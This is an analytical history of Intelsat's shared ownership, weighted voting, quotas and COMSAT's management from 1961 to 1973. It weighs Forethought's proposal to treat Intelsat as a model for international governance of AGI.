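# Intelsat's shared ownership and guaranteed access, and its use as a model for frontier AI

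## Why Intelsat was founded and how satellite service worked

Intelsat was the intergovernmental organization that owned the first global system of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under United States leadership, came under a permanent treaty in 1973 and became a private company in 2001. Its members held shares and votes in proportion to their use of the satellites, and their treaty promised capacity to all areas of the world, on the same terms to every applicant. People now bring up Intelsat in debates about artificial intelligence because it combined shared ownership with guaranteed access. The fullest case for the comparison is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organization Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically useful mental work. Writers who imagine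 an international project to build AGI usually look to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought offers Intelsat as a further model because most uses of AGI would probably be commercial rather than military or scientific.

### How one satellite links many countries

A communications satellite is a radio relay. It receives a signal from an antenna on the ground, amplifies it and sends it back down to any suitable antenna within view. How long the satellite stays in view depends on its height. At nearly 36,000 kilometers above the equator, it circles the Earth in the same time the Earth takes to turn, so it appears to stand still from the ground. This is the geostationary orbit, usually called "synchronous" or "24-hour" in documents of the 1960s. One satellite there has about a third of the globe in view, and three of them, over the Atlantic, Pacific and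 Indian Oceans, cover nearly every inhabited place. Lower satellites cross the sky and set. *Communications Satellites*, Whalen's short history on NASA's website, gives 4,000 miles as the height of Relay, an experimental medium-altitude satellite of 1962. Continuous service from such heights required dozens of satellites and ground antennas that could follow them.

A country that builds one satellite antenna can in principle reach every other country with an antenna under the same satellite, whereas a submarine cable connects only its two ends. Twenty antennas can form 190 pairs, which would take 190 cables to connect directly. Whalen notes that the first transatlantic telephone cable carried 36 simultaneous calls and cost 30 to 50 million dollars. He credits Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, with almost ten times the capacity of the submarine cables at almost a tenth of the price.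 Grosselin, in an article for the *Space Force Journal*, gives a more modest comparison of 240 voice channels on Early Bird with 317 transatlantic telephone circuits already in service in 1965. The saving was still large, because the satellite cost 7 million dollars to develop, or about 29,000 dollars a channel, while the average existing circuit had cost 970,000.

Intelsat's members jointly owned only the space segment, which means the satellites and the facilities that track and control them. Each country owned the earth stations it used, meaning the ground antennas and their equipment. This mattered a good deal for poorer members because early earth stations, with dishes 100 feet across and supercooled amplifiers, cost up to $10 million each, according to Whalen. Guaranteed access therefore covered only capacity in orbit, and a government still had to pay for an earth station before its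 citizens could make a call by satellite.

The members also separated political and commercial roles. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* describes two 1964 agreements, one among governments and the other among communications bodies. In the later treaty language, a Party is a state bound by the Intelsat treaty, while a Signatory is the state, or the telecommunications body it designated, that signed the separate Operating Agreement, invested the money and held the share. Party and Signatory could be nearly the same where a ministry ran the telephones, but the United States was a Party whose Signatory was a private company with shareholders, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT).

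### From Kennedy's speech to COMSAT

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which had a near-monopoly of US long-distance telephony, made the first move in 1960. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, for permission to launch an experimental satellite, which it planned to follow soon with a working system. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council under Kennedy, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984) that President Eisenhower's last budget included no money for government research on communications satellites and assumed that a private company would invest 10 million dollars. Everyone understood that company to be AT&T. In March 1961 Welsh recommended that the government spend the 10 million itself.

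On 12 April, the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson for space programs in which the United States could win, and Johnson proposed a Moon landing in the long run and useful satellites in the meantime. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote to Johnson on 24 April that communications satellites offered the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR." A month later, in the speech that committed the country to the Moon, Kennedy asked Congress for another 50 million dollars to speed up work on communications satellites. Cochetti (2024) says this part of the speech is often forgotten and reads it as a call for an international system. In the vaguer sentence that Grosselin quotes from it, Kennedy looks forward to people in remote areas exchanging messages and watching television, but he doesn't say who would own the satellites.

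That summer, Kennedy's *Letter to the Vice President on the Need for Developing Operational Communications Satellites* (1961) asked for global service, with particular attention to newly developing nations, and his policy statement of 24 July invited all nations to take part. In December the United States took the idea to the United Nations. Part D of the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), better known as Resolution 1721 (XVI), stated the Assembly's belief that satellite communication should be available to all nations "as soon as practicable on a global and non-discriminatory basis." This statement was in the preamble and was not binding. The operative paragraphs asked for studies and for sympathetic treatment of countries that wanted help with their domestic networks. But the phrase remained in use, and the Soviet Union later used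 it against the United States, which had sponsored it.

The US government was divided over who should own the system, though accounts differ on which agencies took which side. According to Forethought, the Defense Department wanted private ownership because it feared that legislation for anything else would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could do the negotiating and because it would look better abroad, and the Justice Department wanted it because it worried about monopoly. Welsh remembered less conflict. He told the COMSAT History Project that his drafting group dropped government ownership because Congress would never have passed it. He said State and Defense were satisfied with his bill and Justice was particularly pleased, while NASA and the FCC disagreed because they wanted only communications carriers to own shares. These accounts may describe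 different months of the debate. Welsh was also recalling his own bill 22 years later, so I would somewhat discount the agreement he described.

Kennedy sent the bill to Congress with a letter calling the subject "essentially private enterprise in character" but vital to national and international interests, and he listed global coverage among its aims. By Welsh's account, a rival bill from Senator Robert Kerr would have sold shares only to carriers, at a million dollars each, giving AT&T control of the company, and it found little support. The administration's bill passed the House by 354 votes to 9 and the Senate by 66 to 11, and became law on 31 August 1962.

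The U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962) authorized a company for profit that would not be a government agency. Its 15 directors, all US citizens, came from three places:

| Directors | Who chose them |
|---|---|
| 6 | Stockholders that were communications carriers |
| 6 | All other stockholders |
| 3 | The President, with the Senate's consent |

According to Welsh, Kerr had the idea of letting the President appoint three directors. Welsh had opposed the idea because it left unclear whether the company was private. The Act reserved half the stock for carriers, but no carrier could vote for more than three directors. AT&T could therefore be the largest owner without choosing all of the carriers' directors, who made up half of the elected board.

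Congress also wrote "nondiscriminatory access" into the Act, but with a narrower meaning than the UN phrase. It protected the system's authorized users, above all AT&T's American competitors. In a separate clause, Congress called for "care and attention" to the needs of poorer countries. A stronger provision applied if the Secretary of State advised that service to a particular foreign point was in the national interest. The FCC then had to start proceedings to require COMSAT and the carriers to provide that service, whether or not the route looked profitable.

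The Act left nearly everything about foreign ownership open. COMSAT could own a system alone or with foreign governments and businesses, and the President had to ensure that foreigners could take part. Welsh admitted to the COMSAT History Project that the drafters had not settled whether other countries would own any of the system or only their ground stations.

### Why the United States shared the system

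Forethought stresses that the US government chose an international system even though it faced no serious pressure from abroad and could have gone ahead alone. The documents in the U.S. State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* largely support this. A position paper for talks in Rome in February 1964 said that the Europeans were several years from launching any communications satellite on their own rockets, and that American bargaining power might be greatest while the US monopoly lasted.

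The United States could build and launch the satellites alone, but an international call also needed an antenna and a willing telephone administration at the other end. Radio frequencies required international agreement too, in a body where each country had one vote. The Rome paper calls some European participation desirable for a commercially viable system. It also considers only leasing channels to the Europeans, which would have left the United States with the most managerial control. The United States had publicly offered shared ownership since at least 1963, when a presidential statement archived by the American Presidency Project promised every interested country a chance to join in ownership, management and use. Countries still had to negotiate how much each would own and on what terms.

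Competition with the Soviet Union is the best-documented motive for founding Intelsat. Rusk's note and Kennedy's letter are evidence from the time, and Welsh named getting ahead of the Soviets as one of the driving forces. The intended audience was the non-aligned world, where long-distance lines were poor or ran through the networks of the former colonial powers. A system that reached those countries would advertise American technology and carry American programs. *"Global" Relationships, International Agreements, and Satellite Communications* (Slotten, 2015) also treats Intelsat as a Cold War initiative that its founders meant to be truly global.

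Slotten, in *Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, takes fairly seriously the American wish to win hearts and minds outside the West. Siddiqi (2025), in his review *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, thinks this is too generous, and suggests that the same events fit a cynical game in which postcolonial states got little while the United States secured decades of dominance. The conduct of the negotiations gives considerable support to Siddiqi's reading. Few countries outside Western Europe were invited, and Johnson, in *Statement by the President on the Agreements*, puts only 18 nations at the conference of July 1964. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, wanted to wait until June to hold talks with Moscow, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along to make Soviet participation a minimal risk. At those talks, in Geneva, the Soviet delegates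 objected that American majority control and the terms for latecomers discriminated against other countries, in breach of Resolution 1721. The Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

Still, the American offer could be both self-interested and genuine. The United States wanted service for everyone under American leadership, and the U.S. State Department paper lists both aims explicitly. Resolution 1721 promised nondiscriminatory availability but not equal votes.

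The other motive was to prevent an AT&T monopoly. Most overseas telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites that needed costly tracking antennas. It was also used to negotiating directly with foreign governments. Forethought argues that, left alone, AT&T would have built a monopoly serving the developed countries. This is plausible, and Welsh's worry about an unregulated private monopoly shows that officials feared one at the time. Slotten, in *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, also describes Kennedy's policy as a reversal of Eisenhower's. The two policies differed less on coverage than on ownership, since Eisenhower had endorsed the goal of global coverage in his last weeks in office, according to Grosselin.

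In *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*, Whalen also disputes the official account, on different grounds. He finds that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft developed most of the technology privately and that a market existed before the government stepped in. He argues that officials intervened to show the world that the United States was in the space race and that the billions it spent would yield something practical. This is compatible with the Cold War motive, but it suggests that the government mostly redirected an existing industry rather than founding one.

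There is strong evidence that public policy changed who owned the system, but much weaker evidence that it determined the choice of orbit. Forethought credits the government with pushing the system toward geostationary satellites, partly because the military wanted them. But in 1964 the Defense Department was planning a medium-altitude system, and Representative Chet Holifield warned President Johnson that if COMSAT chose synchronous satellites, it would not meet the military specifications. The Pentagon had earlier backed a geostationary project, Advent, and canceled it in 1962, which may explain the discrepancy. The State Department expected global coverage from either orbit. Grosselin writes that COMSAT chose geostationary satellites in deference to developing countries, yet those countries were barely represented, and COMSAT had ordered its first satellite before Intelsat existed. Whalen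 says only that COMSAT had a variety of reasons, including cost.

### Chronology

- **25 May 1961:** Kennedy asks Congress for 50 million dollars for communications satellites.
- **20 December 1961:** The UN General Assembly adopts Resolution 1721 (XVI).
- **31 August 1962:** The Communications Satellite Act becomes law.
- **20 August 1964:** Governments and communications bodies sign the interim agreements that create Intelsat.
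- **6 April 1965:** Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, goes into space.
- **July 1969:** Intelsat achieves global coverage, days before the Moon landing.
- **August 1971:** The definitive agreements open for signature.
- **12 February 1973:** The definitive agreements enter into force.
- **2001:** Intelsat's satellite business passes to a private company.
- **13 March 2025:** Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for governing AGI.

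## The 1964 interim arrangements and United States control

According to Forethought, within a month of the Communications Satellite Act the United States government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks on the satellite system. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would use a UN negotiation to delay the system. They also wanted votes weighted by use, which would favor the United States, and expected developing countries to hold out for one vote per nation. They thought most of the opposition would come from European governments, which wanted to protect cable and radio networks to their colonies, so they preferred to bargain with those governments directly.

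### How the two sides struck the bargain

European governments met in May, July and November 1963 to work out whether and how to join an American system. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build a rival, but realized they lacked the technology. They decided to bargain as a bloc. Their joint body, the European Conference on Satellite Communications, had 22 member governments. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* notes that the conference invited the United States and Canada to exploratory talks in Rome in February 1964. Forethought says Washington demanded places for Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. Since the Europeans had invited Canada themselves, American pressure probably mattered more for Japan and Australia.

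COMSAT then tried to avoid dealing with the Europeans as a bloc. At Rome the Americans had agreed to receive a European negotiating group in the spring. On 16 March Chayes explained in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that no date had been set because COMSAT had reconsidered and wanted to talk to countries one at a time or in a small group. He had offered the Europeans informal bilateral sessions, but they refused, saying they were "determined to negotiate in common." A British diplomat told one of the Americans that the British and French governments regarded the political stake as "enormous." A week later Chayes announced that an American delegation would arrive on 6 April. COMSAT resisted bargaining with a bloc at the time, though Forethought may be right that it was faster and so suited the United States overall.

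According to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, representatives of 19 countries attended the final conference in Washington in July. Eleven of the countries signed on 20 August, and the other eight signed later. Another 26 governments that had not taken part in the conference, including India, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Algeria, signed during the six months that the agreement stayed open. The countries that the United States had left out could therefore join quickly, but on terms they had not helped to write.

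In return for early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. Before Rome, American officials had expected the Europeans to press for assurances about the permanent organization, and thought they might have to give them so that COMSAT could manage the interim system. The promise is in Article IX of the treaty, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The members' committee had to recommend definitive arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report covering "all shades of opinion." It had to consider whether a permanent organization with a general conference and an international staff should replace the existing structure. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the governments undertook to seek a new agreement in time for 1 January 1970.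 Whatever form the definitive arrangements took, every member would have a chance to help determine general policy.

Article XV kept the interim terms in force until definitive ones replaced them, so a stalled negotiation would leave American control in place. According to Forethought, the United States wanted the interim period to last as long as possible while its technological lead held. The definitive agreements came into force three years after the target date. The Europeans' ability to leave protected them more than the deadline did. Any government could withdraw on three months' notice if its signatory settled what it owed, and transatlantic service depended on European telephone administrations.

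The Europeans also accepted a single global system and committed money to it. The members estimated the initial cost at $200 million. Britain's share was $16.8 million and COMSAT's was $122 million, which COMSAT could cover from the $200 million it had raised by selling stock in June. Members could decline to contribute to spending above the estimate, but their shares could then shrink. Each investor received part of the satellite revenue, which repaid its capital and provided a return. American taxpayers had already paid to develop the rockets, the system's most expensive prerequisite, so the members' only rocket costs were for adapting them.

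### Quotas and the 17 percent ceiling

Each country's quota determined its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The United States had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0 each. Ten smaller European members shared the remaining 5.7 percent, and the Vatican had the smallest quota, at 0.05 percent.

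The figures came mostly from telephone forecasts, a method American officials later described in papers collected as *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. Planners at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio and telephone networks, met in Rome in 1963 and estimated how much long-distance telephone traffic in 1968 would suit satellites. Traffic experts refined the estimates in Montreal in April 1964. Forethought notes that the count included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

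Telephone traffic was a reasonable guide to early revenue but a poor guide to who might need satellites. The forecasts could not properly account for television, or for places that would get modern communications only through satellites. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Soviet delegates in Geneva asked why the Americans gave television so little weight both in forecasting capacity and in justifying majority control. The quotas also did not follow actual use. By 1967 American officials themselves expected "a substantial imbalance" between quotas and use by 1969.

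Newcomers could take no more than 17 percent between them, and every existing quota shrank in proportion to make room. At the ceiling, the founders would keep 83 percent of what they had started with:

| | August 1964 | Newcomers at 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| 15 European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

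New members could reduce the American quota to no less than 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.63 percent, so the United States kept a majority however many countries joined. This minimum assumes that all the newcomers joined at once. If they joined one by one, each would also dilute the newcomers before it, and the founders would lose slightly less. With a very large number of small arrivals, the American quota would settle near 51.5 percent. COMSAT could lose its majority only by choice, for example by declining to pay its part of later contributions.

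Forethought gives the United States 60.1 percent at the start and a floor of 50.5. These figures can't both be right, because 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9, which is less than a majority. The treaty's annex gives 61.0 in both its English and French lists, and the 1965 journal note gives the same figure. The 19 quotas add up to exactly 100 with 61.0, but to 99.1 with 60.1. Forethought probably transposed two digits, but its conclusion that the American majority was safe still holds.

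The ceiling was much tighter for the newcomers than it looks. The 26 governments that signed in the first six months could have averaged at most 0.65 percent each, and a seat on the governing committee required 1.5 percent. Smaller members could pool their quotas to reach that figure, but newcomers that found no partners had no vote. Denmark, Norway and Sweden together had exactly 1.5 percent, as did Spain and Portugal, and a special clause ensured that no one would lose a seat through dilution.

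### Who could pass or block a budget

The governing body was the Interim Communications Satellite Committee. Article V required it to aim for unanimity and, failing that, to decide by a majority of the votes cast. The United States held a majority by itself, so it could win any ordinary vote. Ordinary votes included decisions that mattered to individual countries, such as whether to approve a particular earth station or allot capacity to it.

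A proposal on any of fourteen listed matters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes, so the threshold was 73.5. The list covered the choice of satellite system, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches, the charge for using the satellites, new members' quotas and COMSAT's pay as manager. The other 18 members had 39 votes between them, so they could not pass a proposal without the United States, which needed at least 12.5 of their votes to pass its own.

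If the Committee had not approved a proposal after 60 days, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for four of the fourteen matters: the satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches. The lower margin applied only to the work needed for the first satellites and for basic global coverage, which the members hoped to reach in late 1967. The margin stayed at 12.5 for later improvements, and it never fell for charges or COMSAT's pay.

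Suppose that COMSAT proposed a budget for the first global satellites in 1964, before any newcomer had joined. The outcome depended on which members supported the United States:

| Supporters besides the United States | Votes they add | First 60 days (12.5 needed) | After 60 days (8.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Britain | 8.4 | Fails | Fails |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
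| France and West Germany | 12.2 | Fails | Passes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and West Germany | 14.6 | Passes | Passes |

For the first 60 days, the Europeans could block the budget if they voted together. They could still block it without Italy or Switzerland, but if Britain, France or West Germany sided with the Americans, that country's votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan were enough to pass it. After 60 days, even a united Europe could not block the budget, because those three non-European countries had exactly the 8.5 votes the Americans needed. Britain had 8.4, so its votes alone were not enough.

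These figures probably did not match by accident. Forethought also concludes that the fallback was meant to stop the Europeans from permanently blocking a decision. The quorum rule used the same 8.5, requiring the members present to hold at least that many more votes than the largest member. If all the Europeans had walked out, the remaining members would have held 69.5 votes, exactly the minimum. But the arrangement also gave the three allies leverage, because if any one of them joined a united Europe in opposition, the budget failed even after 60 days.

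The exact match ended when the first newcomer diluted the founders' quotas, because the margins of 12.5 and 8.5 stayed fixed. At full dilution, Canada, Australia and Japan together had only about 7.1 votes, too few to pass a budget with the United States. Dilution also weakened Europe, because once newcomers held about 4.4 percent, they and the three allies could together supply the 12.5 votes needed to overcome a European block even in the first 60 days. At the 17 percent ceiling, the newcomers could do so without the allies. This assumes the newcomers had seats and voted with the United States. Votes without a representative counted for neither side, which in practice helped whoever wanted to block.

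The United States could veto any decision and controlled routine business alone, but it needed support from other members for the largest decisions. Forethought describes this as primary control for the United States with meaningful influence for its allies. That description is fair for the allies as a group, but a single European country had little influence unless the others supported it, and most newcomers' influence depended on finding partners to share a seat.

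### COMSAT as owner and manager

Article VIII made COMSAT the manager of the system, under the Committee's general policies and specific instructions. COMSAT drafted the annual programs and budgets, collected the members' money and recommended which satellites to build. It then cast 61 percent of the Committee's votes on its own proposals. Once the Committee approved them, COMSAT normally chose the contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and ran the satellites.

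The other members had some protection. COMSAT had to open its accounts to the Committee's members. The Committee could choose technicians from other countries to take part in assessing designs, but only with COMSAT's agreement. COMSAT's fee needed votes from other members under the 12.5 rule, with no fallback. Legal remedies were weaker. COMSAT was not liable to the other members if a satellite failed. The members had undertaken to agree within three months on a tribunal for legal disputes, but the arbitration agreement was not in force when Her Majesty's Stationery Office printed the treaty in 1966.

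COMSAT bore 61 cents of every dollar that Intelsat overpaid for a satellite, which is some reason to trust it to look for a good price. It had the opposite incentive on its own fee, because it received the whole fee while the other members paid 39 percent of it. The rule on the fee therefore applied where COMSAT's interests differed most clearly from those of the other members.

The clearest documented conflict arose before Intelsat existed. In early 1964 COMSAT was negotiating to provide satellite service to the US Defense Department, and one version of the plan reserved about half the global system's capacity for the US government. When American officials described the plan in Europe, the European Conference called it a "political non-starter," according to Chayes, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part. General James O'Connell, Johnson's adviser on telecommunications,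 warned the President about the negotiations in a memorandum that the State Department later published. He believed the military was offering COMSAT financial inducements so that COMSAT and its partners would adopt the type of system the Defense Department wanted. COMSAT would thus have had a large customer with its own requirements while recommending satellites to the whole membership. Under the voting rule that the members signed that August, COMSAT could have won approval for such a choice after 60 days with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan.

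Distrust of American influence continued after the satellites were in service. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* contains a paper on fears in Belgium, France, West Germany and Switzerland that a system under heavy American influence would flood them with unwanted television. The Americans replied, correctly, that Intelsat only relayed signals and had no say over what a broadcaster sent, but this did not address the complaint about who ran Intelsat.

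The case for COMSAT as manager rested on speed and competence. Before Rome, the State Department wanted to bring in other countries without delaying COMSAT's schedule, and COMSAT (1978), a booklet on the company's first fifteen years, still described its mandate as building the system "as expeditiously as practicable." By 1967 American officials were also citing experience. They wanted a single manager with a renewable contract and qualified staff from other member countries, and they preferred COMSAT for continuity. They believed that Intelsat had to be judged mostly by whether it provided good service at low cost, and that this required a different kind of cooperation from that in other international bodies.

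The record partly supports this argument. Early Bird met the treaty's target of 1965, but global coverage came well over a year after the target of late 1967. No other organization had run a commercial satellite system, so it would be hard to show that another manager would have done better. The argument supports hiring an experienced manager, but COMSAT could have managed the system without also voting on its own proposals. American officials expected to have to defend the arrangement. By January 1969, shortly before talks on the definitive agreements opened, the FCC had drafted a paper titled "Manager - Fall Back Position." The definitive agreements eventually removed COMSAT as manager.

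### Contracts and American industry

European governments also wanted work for their own industries. The United States had promised foreign firms only a chance to compete, not a share of the contracts. Article X gave priority to "the best equipment and services at the best price." COMSAT and the Committee had to spread contracts among members, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, delivered price and timeliness. Even this tie-breaker favored American industry, since the United States had a quota of about 61 percent. Applied to the entire 200 million dollars, it would have given European firms about 61 million and American firms 122 million.

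European firms could rarely count on the tie-breaker, because American companies had already built working communications satellites and a European bidder had to match their quality and delivery dates without the same experience. Subcontracts were a more realistic hope, and the treaty extended the principle of proportional shares to major ones, as long as this did not impair the prime contractor's responsibility for the work. The Special Agreement among the communications bodies also exempted contracts that COMSAT had placed before 20 August 1964, including the one for Early Bird. Within four weeks of joining, each new member still had to pay its share of what COMSAT had already spent.

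For later contracts, members could propose qualified firms from their own countries. COMSAT had to consult the Committee before seeking bids on work expected to exceed $500,000 and get its approval before placing any contract above that sum. The Europeans could therefore delay a large award to an American firm for 60 days during the first phase, but COMSAT could then approve it with the support of the three allies, as long as their quotas remained undiluted. These rules made a large American share of the contracts very likely, but they do not establish how large it was.

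Members received technology as well as contracts. They could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and related equipment. A European firm could learn enough to become a better supplier to Intelsat, but it had no free license to use the same inventions in a rival satellite. For inventions a contractor already owned, the Committee was to seek fair and reasonable terms, and information about rockets and launching was excluded. Forethought therefore overstates the benefits of membership when it lists free access to all inventions and technical data among them.

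### How often members voted against each other

Forethought reports that the Committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This doesn't show how many decisions were not unanimous, or whether those were the important ones. Unanimity is also weak evidence that members agreed, because the weighted votes could affect a decision even if no one cast them. A European government that expected to lose on day 61 had good reason to settle earlier for a small concession. The United States had a similar reason to compromise, because on most of the listed matters it could not simply wait for the lower margin.

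Unanimity on the Committee also did not mean that all members agreed. In October 1967 the United States acknowledged that a number of members with smaller quotas had no representative on the Committee, and proposed an annual meeting of all members so that those without a representative could take part directly.

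## Ownership and voting under the 1973 agreements

The conference on permanent arrangements opened in Washington in February 1969. Intelsat had grown to 67 members, but about half the countries in the ITU had not joined, as the Swiss delegation noted in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee I* (1969), the papers of the committee on structure. The interim committee had already agreed unanimously that the new organization should have an assembly, a governing board and a management staff. The conference still had to settle the harder questions of who would legally own the satellites, how much each member's vote would count and how long COMSAT would stay in charge.

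### What the members wanted

The United States wanted Intelsat to remain a joint venture, meaning a partnership with no legal existence apart from its members. The members owned the satellites directly, in undivided shares, and COMSAT usually signed contracts on their behalf. The Americans argued that this worked well enough in a paper in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee II* (1969), the file of the committee on legal questions. COMSAT had signed the contract for the Intelsat IV satellites in this way. The Americans also warned that suppliers might hesitate to deal with a separate organization if they could not pursue its members for its debts, and that COMSAT might lose its tax deductions for its share of Intelsat's expenses.

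The Swiss delegation wanted an organization that could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, as the World Bank could. Intelsat and its other members could make claims against suppliers only through COMSAT, which left governments "in practice dependent on a private corporation controlled by local law." Suppliers also could not sue all the members together, because most governments are immune from suit in foreign courts.

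The joint venture had bought and run working satellites for four years, which supported the American position. But the Swiss complaint was mostly about COMSAT's power, which the American paper did not address. In the paper, the Americans accepted that a joint venture could employ a different manager, so members could in principle have kept the legal form and replaced COMSAT. A substantial majority of the interim committee had preferred a separate legal organization, and the treaty created one.

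Canada also wanted a separate organization. It wanted the managers to belong to the organization, but accepted that the change might take some time.

Malaysia, speaking as a developing country, mainly wanted to prevent regional satellite systems. It feared that rich countries would move their profitable traffic to their own satellites and leave poor countries to pay for the global system. Its delegate urged the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference, and developing countries in particular, to reject regional systems in any form.

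Small members won two concessions before the conference. According to a U.S. government paper, the United States raised its proposed minimum share to 0.05 percent after the interim committee had accepted that figure. Small countries had kept asking for "more than a token of membership." In June 1968 the United States had also suggested that any five members could share a seat on the governing board.

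The 1969 conference ended without a final agreement. The members met again in March 1970 and set up a working group, which planned to meet for a second time in Washington that September, according to COMSAT (1970). By then Intelsat had 76 members. Japan and Australia offered a compromise. In the final text, the United States kept weighted voting on the Board, and COMSAT kept most of the management for up to six more years. The Europeans gained a separate legal organization, a cap on any one country's votes and an end date for COMSAT's contract. Small members received an equal vote in two of the new bodies.

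The agreements entered into force eight days before their deadline. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) gave them eighteen months from their opening for signature on 20 August 1971. They would take effect 60 days after two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted them. Iran, the Philippines and South Korea completed their formalities on 12 December 1972, Argentina on the 13th and Jamaica on the 14th. The agreements entered into force sixty days later, on 12 February 1973. If they had missed the deadline, the interim arrangements and their American majority would have continued.

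The quota condition also let the United States block the agreements, because it still held more than half the quota and the other members could not reach two-thirds without it. It could have kept its majority by refusing to ratify. It ratified anyway, which suggests that it valued a larger and more settled membership more than formal control, or feared that the Europeans would eventually leave. The treaty's terms fit both explanations.

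### How use determined ownership

The definitive agreements replaced the interim quotas, which were based on forecasts, with investment shares that followed actual use. The detailed rules are in the Operating Agreement, printed after the treaty in a combined edition, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

A Signatory's investment share was its percentage of all Signatories' use of the satellites. Intelsat measured use by dividing the utilization charges a Signatory owed for the previous six months by the number of days for which it owed them. A country that had started service only 100 days earlier therefore counted at its full daily rate, but a country with fewer than 90 days of service did not yet count.

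Suppose a Signatory owed $20,000 a day and all Signatories together owed $400,000. Its share would be 5 percent. If the Board called for $60 million to build new satellites, it would have to contribute $3 million. Intelsat would then use its revenue in a fixed order:

1. Pay operating, maintenance and administrative costs.
2. Set aside any operating funds that the Board considered necessary.
3. Repay capital to the Signatories as the satellites depreciated.
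4. Pay what it owed to Signatories that had left.
5. Pay the remaining money to the Signatories as a return on their capital.

The Signatory in the example would receive 5 percent of the repayments and of the return.

Intelsat recalculated the shares every 1 March and whenever a Signatory joined or left. If the same Signatory's use rose to 6 percent of the total, it had to buy another 1 percent of Intelsat from Signatories whose shares had fallen. Intelsat based the price on the original cost of its assets, less depreciation and debts. If that came to $300 million, the extra 1 percent would cost $3 million. The money went to the Signatories selling their shares, so a country that moved its traffic elsewhere got some of its money back.

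This rule removed much of the usual conflict between owners and customers. Suppose the Board set charges that brought in $10 million more than Intelsat needed. A Signatory with 5 percent of the use would pay $500,000 of the excess and, as a 5 percent owner, get $500,000 back. Ownership did not match use exactly, because shares lagged behind use and some members held larger shares than their use justified. Users that were not Signatories received nothing back. But a large owner had little chance of profiting at smaller owners' expense by raising charges, as it could have under fixed quotas.

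Signatories also could not make a large profit by joining early. They sold their shares at depreciated cost, regardless of the system's market value. This favored countries that joined later, because they bought into satellites that had already been launched successfully. Early investors could be rewarded for taking the launch risk only through the return on capital.

The Operating Agreement set no fixed percentage for that return. The Board had to include an allowance for risk and otherwise keep the rate "as close as possible to the cost of money in the world markets." Intelsat paid the return last, so in a bad year the Signatories might not receive all of it. Intelsat added any shortfall to the valuation it used when shares changed hands, so a Signatory whose share was shrinking could recover some of the unpaid return from the buyers.

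Every Signatory had to hold a share of at least 0.05 percent, even if it had no earth station and did not use the satellites. At the original capital ceiling of $500 million, the minimum share would have cost $250,000. The ceiling covered the capital that Signatories had contributed and not yet received back, plus outstanding contract commitments and loans. The Board could raise it by 10 percent, to $550 million, but any further increase needed approval from the Meeting of Signatories.

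Signatories could depart from the formula in a limited way. A Signatory whose share was about to rise could ask for a smaller increase, or none, but only if others agreed to take more. This helped countries whose traffic was growing faster than their budgets. It could also help a wealthy Signatory that wanted a larger stake, although it could not buy one at will.

The formula favored countries with heavy traffic. If a few countries made most of the international calls, they would own most of Intelsat and dominate any vote weighted by investment. The rule can be defended because the same countries would also provide most of the capital. A poor country could get access to satellites costing hundreds of millions of dollars for a contribution proportional to its use, but it would have only a small vote on how to spend the money.

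### Inventions and contracts

Under Article 17 of the Operating Agreement, contractors kept ownership of inventions they made while working for Intelsat unless the Board approved an exception. Signatories and others in member countries could use these inventions free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and for earth stations that worked with them. For other purposes, such as a domestic satellite, they had to agree on fair and reasonable terms with the owner. Free use for earth stations mattered most to countries that already had firms able to build them.

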